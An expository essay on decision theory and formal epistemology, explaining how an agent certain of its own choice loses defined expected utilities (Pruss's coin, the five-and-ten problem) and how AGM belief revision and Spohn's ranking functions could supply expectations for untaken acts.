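# Ranking functions and belief revision: what an agent can expect of acts it is sure it will not take

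## Why certainty about one's own choice breaks expected utility

Belief revision theory is part of formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. According to Lin's *Belief Revision Theory*, its task is to determine which ways of revising beliefs in response to new information are acceptable. Ranking functions, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988, add numbers to this theory by grading how firmly the reasoner disbelieves each statement.

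An agent (a person, or a program with beliefs and preferences) has to compare the outcomes of its options, though it will take only one of them. Once it is certain which one it will take, the standard mathematics no longer gives the other options a value. Belief revision and ranking functions might fill that gap, because they describe how a reasoner can accept something it was sure was false.

### Worlds, probabilities and expected utility

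A possible world is a way things could be, specified in every detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* reports the received view that people believe propositions, and that a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which the corresponding statement is true. The proposition that it will rain tomorrow, for example, is the set of all worlds with rain tomorrow. The same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* likewise treats the act of taking an umbrella as the set of possibilities in which the agent takes it, and assumes that every possibility contains exactly one of the acts open to the agent.

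An agent's probabilities measure its confidence. They spread a total of 1 over the possible worlds, and the probability of a proposition is the share that falls on its worlds. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the fraction of A's share that falls on worlds where B holds too:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0.

The probability that a fair die shows a three, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

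Utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and the weight of each outcome is its probability given the act:

EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o|A) × U(o).

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker puts the probability of rain at 0.6. With an umbrella she stays dry but has something to carry, which is worth 5 to her in any weather. Without one she gets wet (worth 0) or walks dry with her hands free (worth 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended, uses the ratio above for P(o|A).

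### A coin that a rational agent will not load

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026), in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, gives a small example in which the proviso on the ratio causes trouble. Someone is about to toss a coin, and the agent will get $5 on heads and $1 on tails. Before the toss the agent can leave the coin fair (F) or load it (L) so that tails has a probability of 3/4. With dollars as utilities, the sums are:

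EU(F) = 1/2 × $5 + 1/2 × $1 = $3

EU(L) = 1/4 × $5 + 3/4 × $1 = $2

The agent should leave the coin fair. Suppose it is perfectly rational and knows this about itself. Then it knows that it will leave the coin fair, so P(L) = 0. But the 1/4 and 3/4 in the second sum are the conditional probabilities P(heads|L) and P(tails|L), and when P(L) = 0 each of them is 0/0. The expected utility of loading the coin is then undefined instead of $2, and the agent cannot compare it with the $3 expected from leaving the coin fair. Pruss adds that an agent that cannot compare its options has no guarantee of choosing F, so P(L) is no longer 0 and the ratios are defined again. But then the agent sees that F is better, so P(L) returns to 0 and the ratios are undefined once more.

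A reader who commented on the example objected that its description fixes the two numbers at 1/4 and 3/4, whatever the agent believes about its choice. This is right about the coin, but it doesn't explain how the agent's beliefs can contain those numbers if the agent can only calculate them as ratios with a denominator of zero. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls this the zero denominator problem and gives an example that involves no choice. An agent learns that a die landed odd, and so gives probability 0 to its having landed even. The probability that the die landed even, given that it landed even, is surely 1, yet the ratio is 0/0. Hájek concludes that the ratio only constrains conditional probability where the denominator is positive, and that probability theory should take conditional probability as its basic notion. Pruss considers the same remedy for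 the coin and remarks that it brings its own complications.

Causal decision theory, the main rival of the evidential kind, starts from the probabilities of states of the world outside the agent's control and asks what the act would lead to in each state. Pruss says that it ends up with the same problem. That seems too quick for the version that derives from the statistician Leonard Savage, which multiplies the probability of each state by a function giving the outcome of the act in that state, and which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, does not require acts to have probabilities. If the set-up supplies that function for the loaded coin, the $2 comes out as before. Later versions obtain the function by conditioning objective chances on the act, and there an act with no chance of happening brings the zero back. So the causal theorist escapes if the agent already has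 an account of what the act would bring, and the difficulty is to say where such an account comes from. (Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi go further and deny that a deliberating agent should have probabilities for its own acts, which would leave Jeffrey's ratio undefined for every option.)

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the obstacles facing an agent that reasons about a world it is part of, uses a simpler form of the same difficulty as its central example. An agent that cares only about money may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. If it treats itself as one more object in the environment, it can come to know its own behaviour. If it is sure that it will take the $10, then P(takes the $5) = 0, and its expected utility conditional on taking the $5 is 0/0, which is undefined.

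In that case the gap does little harm, since the agent takes the $10 anyway. It is worse if the agent has become sure that it will take the $5. The expected utility of taking the $10 is then undefined, and nothing in the agent's probabilities shows that it is making a mistake. *5 and 10*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives a version in which the agent knows that it maximises money. It reasons that if it takes the $5, then $5 must be more than $10, and concludes that it should take the $5.

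The agent's certainty can also come from something other than her view of her own rationality. Dominic McCarty, commenting on a later post by Pruss, imagined a choice between a guaranteed $2 and a guaranteed $1 in which the chooser knows infallibly, perhaps from God, that she will not pick the $2. She then cannot compute what picking the $2 is worth to her. Pruss accepted that this is a serious problem if she chooses deterministically. If she chooses freely, he thinks the case is impossible, because her knowledge would have to come both before the choice, as a basis for it, and after it.

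People do not get stuck in this way. Demski and Garrabrant, in the version of their text published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI safety), describe someone who knows she will take the $10 and asks herself what would happen if she took the $5. Her answer may be absurd, for example that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she still sees that the $5 is the worse option. A formal agent can do the reverse, sticking with the $5 because of an equally absurd prediction about what would happen if it took the $10.

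### "If" as a material conditional

An agent could try to avoid the ratio and reason with plain sentences of the form "if I take it, then...". The reading of "if" that logic textbooks teach is the material conditional, on which "if A, then C" is false when A is true and C is false, and true in every other case. Applied to the $10 note it gives this:

| The agent takes the $10 | The agent gets nothing | "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" |
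|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A material conditional that begins "if the agent takes the $10" is true whenever the agent leaves the $10 alone. An agent certain that it will leave the $10 must therefore be certain both that "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and that "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million". These conflicting expectations don't help it choose, just as it couldn't choose when the conditional probability ratio was undefined and it had no expectation at all. This reasoning can even lead an agent that searches for proofs about its own behaviour to take the $5.

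The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of someone who is warned, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", and then does not touch it. On the material reading, the warning is true simply because the person did not touch the wire. On rival readings, its truth depends on such things as whether the wire was live. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, for instance, the warning is true if the person gets a shock in a possible situation where they touch the wire and as little else as possible differs from the actual situation. Stalnaker's reading is much closer to what a chooser wants to know.

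Defenders of the material conditional reply that people who are certain A is false have no use for thoughts that begin "if A", so it hardly matters how the theory treats them. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that such conditionals then "cease to mean anything". This reply may be good enough for a mathematician, but it fails for choice, because an agent that is sure it will not take the $5 is normally sure because of what it thinks taking the $5 would bring. The problem also arises well short of certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a voter who thinks the Republicans will probably lose and rejects the claim that they will double income tax if they win. Her opinions are not odd, but the material reading makes them inconsistent, because anyone who thinks A unlikely must then think "if A,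 then C" likely, whatever C is.

### Why a little doubt is not enough

One reply is that nobody is perfectly rational. If a slip is always possible, P(L) is tiny but positive and the ratio is defined. Several philosophers have held that a rational agent gives probability 0 only to impossibilities. Hájek objects that the standard rule for learning from evidence itself assigns probability 0 to some possibilities, as it does with the die.

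Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, is not satisfied with the reply either. He says that although he may be quite imperfect, he has no chance of choosing a year of torture over a donut. He is more confident in an argument from Good's Theorem. The theorem is usually taken to mean that, under certain independence conditions, a perfectly rational choice made with more information has an expected value at least as high as one made with less. This is false of agents who make mistakes, so applying the theorem requires making sense of an agent that is certain to choose the best option.

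Even if doubt about its own choice gives an agent a defined expected utility for an act, the value may be wrong. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. Its expectation for the right-hand path therefore describes what would happen if it were damaged. If that is why the agent always goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong.

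Pruss (2026), in *More on wagers for the perfectly rational*, reaches a similar result with two bets on a fair coin. W1 pays on heads, $1 to a perfectly rational agent and $3 to any other. W2 pays on tails, $2 to a perfectly rational agent and $1 to any other. Pruss finds it obvious that an agent 99% sure of its own perfect rationality should take W2. With the 99% held fixed, W2 is worth just under $1 and W1 about 51 cents. But if W2 is the rational bet, only an imperfect agent takes W1, so conditional on taking W1 the agent can expect half of $3, or $1.50. The ratio is defined, and evidential decision theory now recommends W1. Unlike the cosmic ray case, this one is contrived, since its payoffs depend directly on how rational the agent is.

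### What a usable expectation must be like

An expectation about an act that the agent will not take has to pass three tests before the agent can choose by it.

- It must be defined, so that there is an answer at all. The ratio fails this test when the act has probability zero.
- It must be graded, which means that it comes in degrees the agent can weigh. With either of Pruss's coins the agent may get $5 and may get $1. If it could only sort outcomes into possible and impossible, it would think the same of both coins and have no reason to leave the coin fair.
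- It must be non-trivial, which means that it depends on what the act would do. If the loading went 3/4 towards heads, L would be worth 3/4 × $5 + 1/4 × $1 = $4, and the agent should load the coin. With the material conditional, an agent certain of leaving the coin fair would accept the same conditionals about L whichever way the loading went. The agent with the cosmic ray does little better, because its forecast for the right-hand path would be bad almost regardless of what lay along it.

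How hard the tests are to pass depends on how firmly the agent has excluded the act. An act is disbelieved if the agent believes it will not perform the act but still recognises possibilities in which it does. An act is ruled out if the agent recognises no such possibilities, for instance because it has proved that it will not perform the act.

An act with probability zero may be merely disbelieved, or it may be ruled out altogether. As Hájek notes, a fair coin could land heads on every toss forever, though this has probability 0. Pruss regards conditioning on one exact stopping point of a spinner as a technical problem, and conditioning on the empty set as "simply nonsense". His own coin example can be read either way. L is disbelieved if the agent is merely sure that it will be rational this time, but ruled out if the agent is rational by nature, because then it loads the coin in no possible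 world. Replying to comments on the example, Pruss adds a bonus of one cent for being essentially rational. Loading the coin is then worth $2.01, because the agent can count on the cent whatever it does, but also $2.00, because whoever loads the coin is not essentially rational and does not get the cent.

### Why belief revision looks promising

People routinely learn things that they were sure were false. For example, a woman who is certain that a shop is open finds the door locked. She gives up a belief or two, perhaps about the opening hours or the day of the week, and keeps the rest. If she had given the locked door probability 0, probability theory's usual rule for learning cannot describe this change. *Probability, Rational Belief, and Belief Change* explains that her new probabilities would be undefined because the rule would divide by zero. The same division by zero left the loaded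 coin without a value.

If a person believes that a door is open, a theory of belief revision has to determine, before she changes her mind, what she would believe on learning that it is locked. Such a theory can also apply to propositions about what the reasoner herself will do, so an agent that is sure of taking the $10 could already have a definite view of how things would stand if it learned that it had taken the $5. Spohn had a wider aim when he introduced ranking functions in his 1988 paper *Ordinal Conditional Functions*. He thought that the theory of plain belief lagged far behind probability theory, which had a good account of how evidence and counter-evidence weigh against each other, and he wanted to raise it "to the level of probabilistic theorizing". An agent needs a theory of this kind to weigh an act it believes it won't perform against the one it expects to perform.

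## AGM revision: taking on a proposition believed false

In the standard theory of belief revision, a person believes a proposition, believes its negation or has no view. The theory doesn't represent degrees of belief, such as being 60% sure. It is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published its central paper in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had come to the subject from studying how legal codes change.

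### Belief sets and the postulates for changing them

AGM represents a person's beliefs by a belief set K, which contains everything she takes to be true. K must be consistent and closed under logical consequence, so whatever follows from members of K is also in K. Nobody believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so Isaac Levi took K to contain what a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has thought it through.

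*Ordinal Conditional Functions* puts the same thing more compactly, with a single non-empty set C of worlds that the person has not excluded. She believes a proposition if it is true in every world in C.

Suppose she now accepts a new proposition A. If A is true in some of the worlds in C, she keeps those worlds and discards the rest. This change is called expansion, and its result is written K+A. But A may be false in every world in C, as "I take the $10" is for an agent convinced that it will take the $5. Expansion would then leave no worlds. K+A would contain a contradiction, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it would contain every sentence of the language. Revision, written K∗A, handles both cases. Levi described it as first giving up enough of K that not-A no longer follows, and then adding A.

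There are usually several ways to give up enough old beliefs to make room for a new one. Huber's *Ranking Theory* uses the example of Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday and thinks weather forecasts are never wrong. She learns that the forecast predicts rain for both days. She must then give up either her belief that Wednesday will be sunny or her trust in forecasts, and logic does not determine which. If she is more reluctant to give up her trust in forecasts, she stops expecting sunshine on Wednesday and keeps her other beliefs, including that it will rain on Tuesday.

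AGM leaves that reluctance to the agent and lays down general conditions that every revision has to meet. There are eight in Huber's list.

| Postulate | Formally | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A is in K∗A | The agent believes the new proposition |
| Consistency | If A is consistent, so is K∗A | The agent doesn't end up contradicting itself |
| Preservation | If not-A is not in K, then K ⊆ K∗A | If the news is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent drops none of them |
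| Inclusion | K∗A ⊆ K+A | The agent adds nothing that doesn't follow from its old beliefs and the news together |
| Closure | K∗A contains all its own consequences | The result is again a belief set |
| Congruence | If A and B are logically equivalent, K∗A = K∗B | The wording of the news makes no difference |
| Conjunction 1 | K∗(A and B) ⊆ (K∗A)+B | Revising by "A and B" yields nothing beyond revising by A and then adding B |
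| Conjunction 2 | If not-B is not in K∗A, then (K∗A)+B ⊆ K∗(A and B) | If B is compatible with the result of revising by A, revising by "A and B" yields all of that result with B added |

(The sign ⊆ means "is contained in".) Several of these postulates place no constraint on revision by an act that the agent believes it will not perform. Preservation applies only to propositions compatible with the agent's beliefs, and inclusion holds trivially because K+A already contains every sentence. The remaining postulates require that the agent believe A, that its revised beliefs be consistent and closed under logical consequence, and that its revision by A fit its revisions by more detailed propositions, such as "I take the $10 and the note is torn". They do not determine which old beliefs the agent keeps.

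Two of the postulates, success and preservation, are in dispute. Success rules out a person who finds some statement so implausible that nothing could make her believe it. That matters less for choice, because an agent working out how things would stand if it took the $10 has no report to reject. Lin adapts an example from Stalnaker to challenge preservation. Someone believes that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so she gives up her beliefs about those two but still believes that Satie was French. For all she now knows, Verdi was French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. This is compatible with everything she believes, yet it seems reasonable to stop believing that Satie was French, since all three may have been Italian. Lin leaves open whether defenders of preservation can explain the example away.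 He also describes a weaker system that drops preservation but keeps success and consistency, so a person who sides with the critics still gets a consistent set of beliefs for each consistent supposition.

### Spheres and simple conditional functions

In 1988 Adam Grove modelled AGM revision with nested spheres of worlds. The innermost sphere is C, and each larger sphere adds less plausible worlds. For every consistent A, there must be a smallest sphere that contains A-worlds (worlds in which A is true). To revise by A, the agent replaces C with the A-worlds in that sphere. Grove proved that every system of this kind yields a revision satisfying all eight postulates, and that every revision satisfying them comes from such a system. The spheres amount to a plausibility order, which ranks worlds from least to most disbelieved and allows ties.

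Spohn reached the same structure from the other end. He begins with a function g that takes any non-empty proposition A and returns the set of worlds that the agent would leave open after accepting A. With ∩ for the worlds that two sets share, and ∅ for the empty set, g has to satisfy two clauses:

(a) ∅ ≠ g(A) ⊆ A

(b) if g(A) ∩ B ≠ ∅, then g(A ∩ B) = g(A) ∩ B

Clause (a) covers success and consistency, since accepting A leaves at least one world open and A is true in every world left open. Clause (b) concerns more detailed news. If B is true in some of the worlds left open after accepting A, then accepting A and B together leaves open exactly those worlds. When A is the set W of all worlds, g(A) is the agent's present core C, and clause (b) becomes the rule for compatible news, which is to keep the worlds of C where the news is true.

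Spohn calls g a simple conditional function and proves that each such function corresponds to exactly one well-ordered partition of the worlds. The partition puts each world in exactly one of a sequence of non-empty layers, E0, E1, E2 and so on. The value g(A) is the part of A that lies in the first layer containing any world in A.

The proof builds the layers from g one at a time. The first, E0, is g(W). Applying g to the worlds outside E0 gives E1, applying it to the worlds outside both gives E2, and so on until no worlds remain. Take any proposition A, let E be the first layer containing A-worlds, and let R be the set of worlds outside all earlier layers, so that E = g(R). A lies inside R because no earlier layer contains A-worlds. Since g(R) overlaps A, clause (b) gives g(A) = g(R ∩ A) = g(R) ∩ A = E ∩ A, as claimed. Spohn notes that the theorem was already in David Lewis's 1973 work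 on counterfactual conditionals.

An agent with a plausibility order therefore has an answer for every act that it performs in at least one world, however implausible that world is, and division by zero cannot arise. The order gives no answer for an act that occurs in no world, because g has no value for the empty set. Acts that the agent has proved it will not perform need separate treatment.

### The Ramsey test

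Frank Ramsey also suggested how such answers could give "if" a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* describes his test as hypothetically adding the "if" clause to one's beliefs. In AGM terms, a person accepts "if A, then B" exactly when B is in K∗A. On this reading, an agent that is sure it will leave the $10 can't accept both "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because K∗A must be consistent and so can't contain both outcomes. Under the material conditional, the agent had to accept both.

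Gärdenfors proved in the 1980s that if conditionals count as beliefs and belong to K, the test is incompatible with a set of plausible postulates for revision. Suppose a ball lies under one of three cups, and Ann and Ben start with the same beliefs and don't know which cup it is under. Ann hears that it is under cup 1 or cup 2. If she then learned that it was not under cup 1, she would conclude that it was under cup 2, so her K contains "if it is not under cup 1, it is under cup 2". Ben hears that it is under cup 1 or cup 3, so his K contains "if it is not under cup 1, it is under cup 3". Now both learn that the ball is under cup 1. This is compatible with what each of them believed, so by preservation neither drops a conditional. Expansion gives them the same belief set, which must therefore contain both conditionals. If they then learned that cup 1 was empty, they would have to believe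 that the ball was under cup 2 and under cup 3, which violates consistency.

Levi avoided triviality by accepting the test but keeping the conditionals out of K. *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* (Leitgeb 2010) classifies the possible ways to avoid triviality and develops one in which conditionals only license inferences and do not describe anything. This is enough for a chooser, which has to work out what it would believe on accepting that it takes the $10 and can do so without storing the conditional as a further belief.

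Spohn had a different reservation. If revision only describes how beliefs change, a conditional read in Ramsey's way means that A is a reason to believe B, but not that A would cause B. An agent deciding what to do may well care about the difference, and whether revision is the right way to change beliefs when considering an act is a separate question.

### Two orders for five-and-ten

The agent from *Embedded Agency* is convinced that it will take the $5, and three worlds are enough to put it through the machinery:

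- w5, in which it takes the $5 and gets $5
- w10, in which it takes the $10 and gets $10
- w0, in which it takes the $10 and gets nothing, perhaps because the note is a forgery.

The agent's core contains only w5. The proposition "I take the $10" is {w10, w0}, which is false at w5, so conditional probability would give the agent no answer. Revision does give one, and it depends on how w10 and w0 are ordered by plausibility.

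| Plausibility order, most plausible first | Belief now | Belief after revising by "I take the $10" |
|---|---|---|
| Order P: w5, then w10, then w0 | It takes the $5 and gets $5 | It gets $10 |
| Order N: w5, then w0, then w10 | It takes the $5 and gets $5 | It gets nothing |
| Order T: w5, then w10 and w0 tied | It takes the $5 and gets $5 | It gets $10 or nothing |

With order P, the agent accepts "if I take the $10, I get $10". Since $10 is better than $5, it has a reason to change its mind. With order N, it accepts "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and stays with the $5. Demski and Garrabrant warned of this absurd prediction, and here the agent holds it without contradicting itself.

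Both orders satisfy every postulate, as Grove's theorem guarantees and a short check confirms. Each g returns the frontmost world of the set it is given. Clause (a) holds because that world belongs to the set. Clause (b) holds because, if the set shrinks but still contains that world, the world is still frontmost. Of the seven non-empty sets of worlds, the two functions disagree only on {w10, w0}, the one proposition that the agent needs for its choice. Both return w5 for the four sets that contain it, and the other two sets contain a single world each.

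Order T behaves like a drastic operation described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whenever the news contradicts K, the agent drops all its old beliefs and keeps only the news and what follows from it. If an agent did this when supposing that it takes the $10, it would forget what the notes are worth and everything else it knew. This operation also satisfies the AGM postulates.

A further axiom against order N would also rule out cases where the order is sensible. If a cashier has warned the agent that the $10 note is forged, w0 ought to come before w10. Lin observes that the constraints in this literature are formal and ignore what beliefs are about, so an axiom of the usual kind could not distinguish the warned agent from the confused one. Spohn was pessimistic about adding constraints on content. He wrote that all attempts to state objective principles for rearranging beliefs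 after contradictory news had failed. His own layers were only meant to record how the agent's beliefs would change.

The same freedom exists in ordinary cases. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Logically, their belief sets are the same. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Neither is unreasonable, and AGM models the difference by giving them the same belief set but different plausibility orders.

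Rohit Parikh and others have proposed postulates that protect beliefs unconnected to the new information. Most versions treat two propositions as connected only if they share an elementary statement. "The agent takes the $10" and "the $10 note is genuine" would be unconnected, so an agent that believes the note is genuine would still believe it while supposing that it takes the $10. This would exclude the confused use of order N, but it would also force Bob to reason as Abe does, because the party's support and Ms Smith's vote share no elementary statement either. Considering only vocabulary leaves out connections that an agent believes in and relies on when choosing between acts.

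### Belief without weights

Even a sensible plausibility order yields only plain belief, without degrees. In Pruss's coin example, an agent sure that it will leave the coin fair can still revise by "I load the coin". If the heads world and the tails world lie in the same layer, the agent then believes only that the coin will land heads or tails, whichever way the coin is loaded. If the tails world lies nearer, it believes outright that the coin will land tails and expects $1, although loading the coin is worth $2.

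The second treatment can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose the coin has a 51% chance of tails and the agent can choose between the toss and a sure $2.50. The toss is worth 0.49 × $5 + 0.51 × $1 = $2.96, but an agent that believes the likelier result values it at $1 and takes the sure money. The layers don't help, because they only rank worlds by plausibility. A world in E2 is less plausible than one in E1, but the theory doesn't define how much less.

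### The second revision

The theory's account of learning is also faulty, because AGM revision yields a new belief set but no new ordering to go with it. On Tuesday, to Sophia's surprise, the sun shines. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always right, and what she should now believe depends on whether she trusts her hearing or forecasts more. Her old ordering doesn't help, since it belonged to her state before she heard the forecast.

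An agent with a full plausibility order can answer "what if I took the $10?". If it then learns something that contradicts its beliefs, about the notes or anything else, it is left with only a belief set and again cannot answer the question. Gärdenfors and Hans Rott concluded more generally that a theory must represent the agent's state in the same way before and after a change. Gärdenfors had also proposed keeping one ordering of beliefs by importance fixed through all changes. Spohn objected that the ordering is part of the agent's state and should be able to change too.

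So the revision has to produce a new set of layers. Spohn tried two rules and rejected both. The first, which later writers call lexicographic revision, puts all the worlds in which the news is true ahead of all the others and keeps the order within each group. The second, later called natural revision, moves only the most plausible of those worlds to the front and leaves everything else in place.

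Lexicographic revision cannot be undone. In the three worlds of five-and-ten, revising by "I take the $10" turns both w5, w10, w0 and w10, w5, w0 into w10, w0, w5, and leaves w10, w0, w5 unchanged. Since three different states lead to the same result, no rule could recover the agent's earlier state. The information is lost because lexicographic revision deletes the layers it empties and keeps no record of where they were.

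It also makes the order of unrelated news matter. Suppose someone with no opinions hears that the shop is shut and then that the bus is late. Her layers, from most to least plausible, are now: both reports true, only the bus report true, only the shop report true, neither true. If she had heard the reports in the opposite order, the two middle layers would be swapped. If she had heard them in a single sentence, the last three would form one layer. When she later learns that one of the reports was wrong, she will keep believing whichever she heard last, or neither if she heard them together. Spohn grants that order may matter when reports conflict, but pieces of information normally just accumulate.

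His third complaint is that the rule treats every report as almost certain. It ranks even the least plausible world in which the report is true above the most plausible world in which it is false, which only the most certain information could justify.

Natural revision does no better on reversal or on the order of news, and it has the opposite fault of accepting the news too weakly. Suppose the agent starts with the order w5, w10, w0 and learns that it has taken the $10. Its order becomes w10, w5, w0. If it then finds that it has not received $10, the most plausible remaining world is w5. This one unexpected result makes it give up what it had just learned and conclude that it took the $5. Lexicographic revision would have left it believing that it took the $10 and got nothing.

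Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates for repeated revision in 1997. Revision must preserve the plausibility order among worlds where the new proposition is true, and likewise among worlds where it is false. It must also not make any world where the proposition is true less plausible relative to a world where it is false. Lexicographic and natural revision both meet these conditions, and Huber remarks that many conflicting methods do.

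Spohn drew two conclusions from these failures. First, the input to a revision must include how firmly the agent accepts the news. One rule makes the agent accept it too firmly and the other not firmly enough, so no single degree of firmness suits all news. Second, layers should be allowed to stay empty, since reversal fails because emptied layers disappear. Two agents can then order the worlds in the same way and still be in different states, because the gaps between the worlds differ. Since the gaps now matter, the position of a layer becomes a number that the agent can add and subtract. Spohn's ranking functions supply these numbers. Huber (2013) points out in *Belief Revision II* that each ranking function still yields a system of spheres, so everything that AGM guarantees carries over.

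## Ranking functions: grades of disbelief and conditional ranks

A ranking function, written κ, gives each possible world a number that grades how firmly the agent disbelieves it. The agent does not disbelieve worlds at 0. A world at 1 would surprise it, a world at 2 would surprise it more, and a world it excludes altogether has rank ∞. Some world must have rank 0, because the agent can't disbelieve every possibility. Unlike the layers of a plausibility order, ranks can leave gaps, so an agent may have worlds at 0, 3 and 4 but none at 1 or 2.

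### Ranks and firmness

The rank of a proposition is the rank of its least disbelieved world. *Ordinal Conditional Functions* compares a proposition to a team in a race that is placed wherever its best member finishes. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, states the theory as three axioms about propositions:

κ(W) = 0

κ(∅) = ∞

κ(A ∪ B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}

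W is the set of all worlds, ∅ is the empty set, and A ∪ B is the set of worlds in which A or B is true. By the third axiom, if rain has rank 2 and snow has rank 5, then "rain or snow" has rank 2.

Every world belongs to either A or not-A, so the smaller of κ(A) and κ(not-A) must be κ(W), which is 0. The agent therefore never disbelieves both A and not-A. If both have rank 0, it believes neither, so a rank of 0 for A is not enough for the agent to believe A. The agent believes A when it disbelieves not-A, and the rank of not-A measures how firmly it believes A.

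An agent that believes A with firmness 2 and B with firmness 5 also believes "A and B" with firmness 2, because the conjunction is false if either A or B is false, and the less surprising of these two possibilities has rank 2. The axioms thus make the agent's beliefs consistent and closed under logical consequence, as AGM requires, and also give each belief a degree of firmness.

### What the agent expects of the $10

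The three worlds of five-and-ten, in the sensible order P, might have these ranks:

| World | What happens | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| w5 | The agent takes the $5 and gets $5 | 0 |
| w10 | The agent takes the $10 and gets $10 | 3 |
| w0 | The agent takes the $10 and gets nothing | 4 |

"I take the $10" is true in w10 and w0, so its rank is the smaller of 3 and 4. The agent believes with firmness 3 that it will leave the $10 alone. To find out what it expects if it takes the $10, one subtracts the rank of the act from the rank of the act together with each outcome. This gives the conditional rank:

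κ(B|A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A), provided that κ(A) is finite.

| Proposition | Rank | Rank given "I take the $10" |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the $5 | 0 | ∞ |
| It takes the $10 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| It gets $5 | 0 | ∞ |
| It gets $10 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| It gets nothing | 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

Taking the note has rank 3. The agent disbelieves "I get $10", but on the supposition that it takes the note, it believes this with firmness 1. The subtraction that gives the conditional rank is always defined, because a disbelieved act has a finite rank.

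Rearranging the definition gives κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B|A). Taking the $10 and getting nothing is as far-fetched as taking the $10, plus however far-fetched it would then be to get nothing. The economist G. L. S. Shackle's earlier theory of "potential surprise" has the same rule for "or" as Spohn's, but for "and" it takes the larger of the two grades instead of their sum. In five-and-ten, the agent's disbelief in taking the note has grade 3 and its disbelief in a forgery has grade 1. Under Shackle's rule, w10 and w0 would both have grade 3, so the milder disbelief in a forgery would have no effect. *Ordinal Conditional Functions* identifies the lack of a workable account of conditional grades as the essential weakness of Shackle's theory.

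The rank of 4 can follow from the agent's other opinions. Suppose the agent believes with firmness 1 that the $10 note is genuine and thinks that its own choice has no bearing on the matter. In Spohn's definition, two propositions are independent when their ranks add up: κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B), and likewise for their negations. Taking a forged $10 note then has rank 3 + 1 = 4, so the agent's forecast for an act it won't perform comes from an ordinary belief about a banknote. A plausibility order can't express this kind of independence well. The best definition Spohn could find for such an order makes everything the agent believes independent of everything on which it has no view, which he thought "much too much independence".

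Whether firmness 1 counts as belief depends on where one sets the threshold. If an agent believes A only when not-A has a rank above 1, its beliefs are still consistent and closed, but it has no view on whether taking the $10 brings $10. Raidl and Rott showed in *Threshold-based belief change* that many of the AGM postulates still hold when the threshold is raised, but preservation fails. Suppose that "A and B" has rank 1, "not-A and B" has rank 2, and no not-A world has a rank below 2. With the threshold at 1, the agent believes A, and B is compatible with its beliefs. But κ(not-A|B) = 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent stops believing A when it accepts B. Someone convinced by Stalnaker's example of the three composers can therefore keep ranking functions and raise the threshold.

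### Changing one's mind by a stated amount

Spohn's rule for accepting news is called conditionalization. It takes a proposition A and the firmness x with which the agent accepts it, and gives each world w a new rank:

- κ(w) − κ(A), if A is true in w
- κ(w) − κ(not-A) + x, if A is false in w.

The ranks of the worlds where A is true all shift by the same amount so that the lowest becomes 0, and the ranks of the worlds where A is false all shift by the same amount so that the lowest becomes x. This preserves the differences in rank within each group. Both A and not-A must have a finite rank beforehand.

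Suppose that the agent which expected to take the $5 finds a $10 note in its hand. It may accept with firmness 1 or with firmness 2 that it has taken the $10:

| World | Before | After, with firmness 1 | After, with firmness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| w10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| w0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In both cases it now believes that it gets $10. Then it finds that it has not received $10, which excludes w10. If it accepted the earlier news with firmness 2, w0 is the more plausible remaining world, and it concludes that the note was forged. If it accepted the news with firmness 1, w0 and w5 are equally plausible, and it no longer has a view on which note it took. Lexicographic revision and natural revision each fix one answer to such cases in the rule, but here the answer depends on how good the agent's evidence was.

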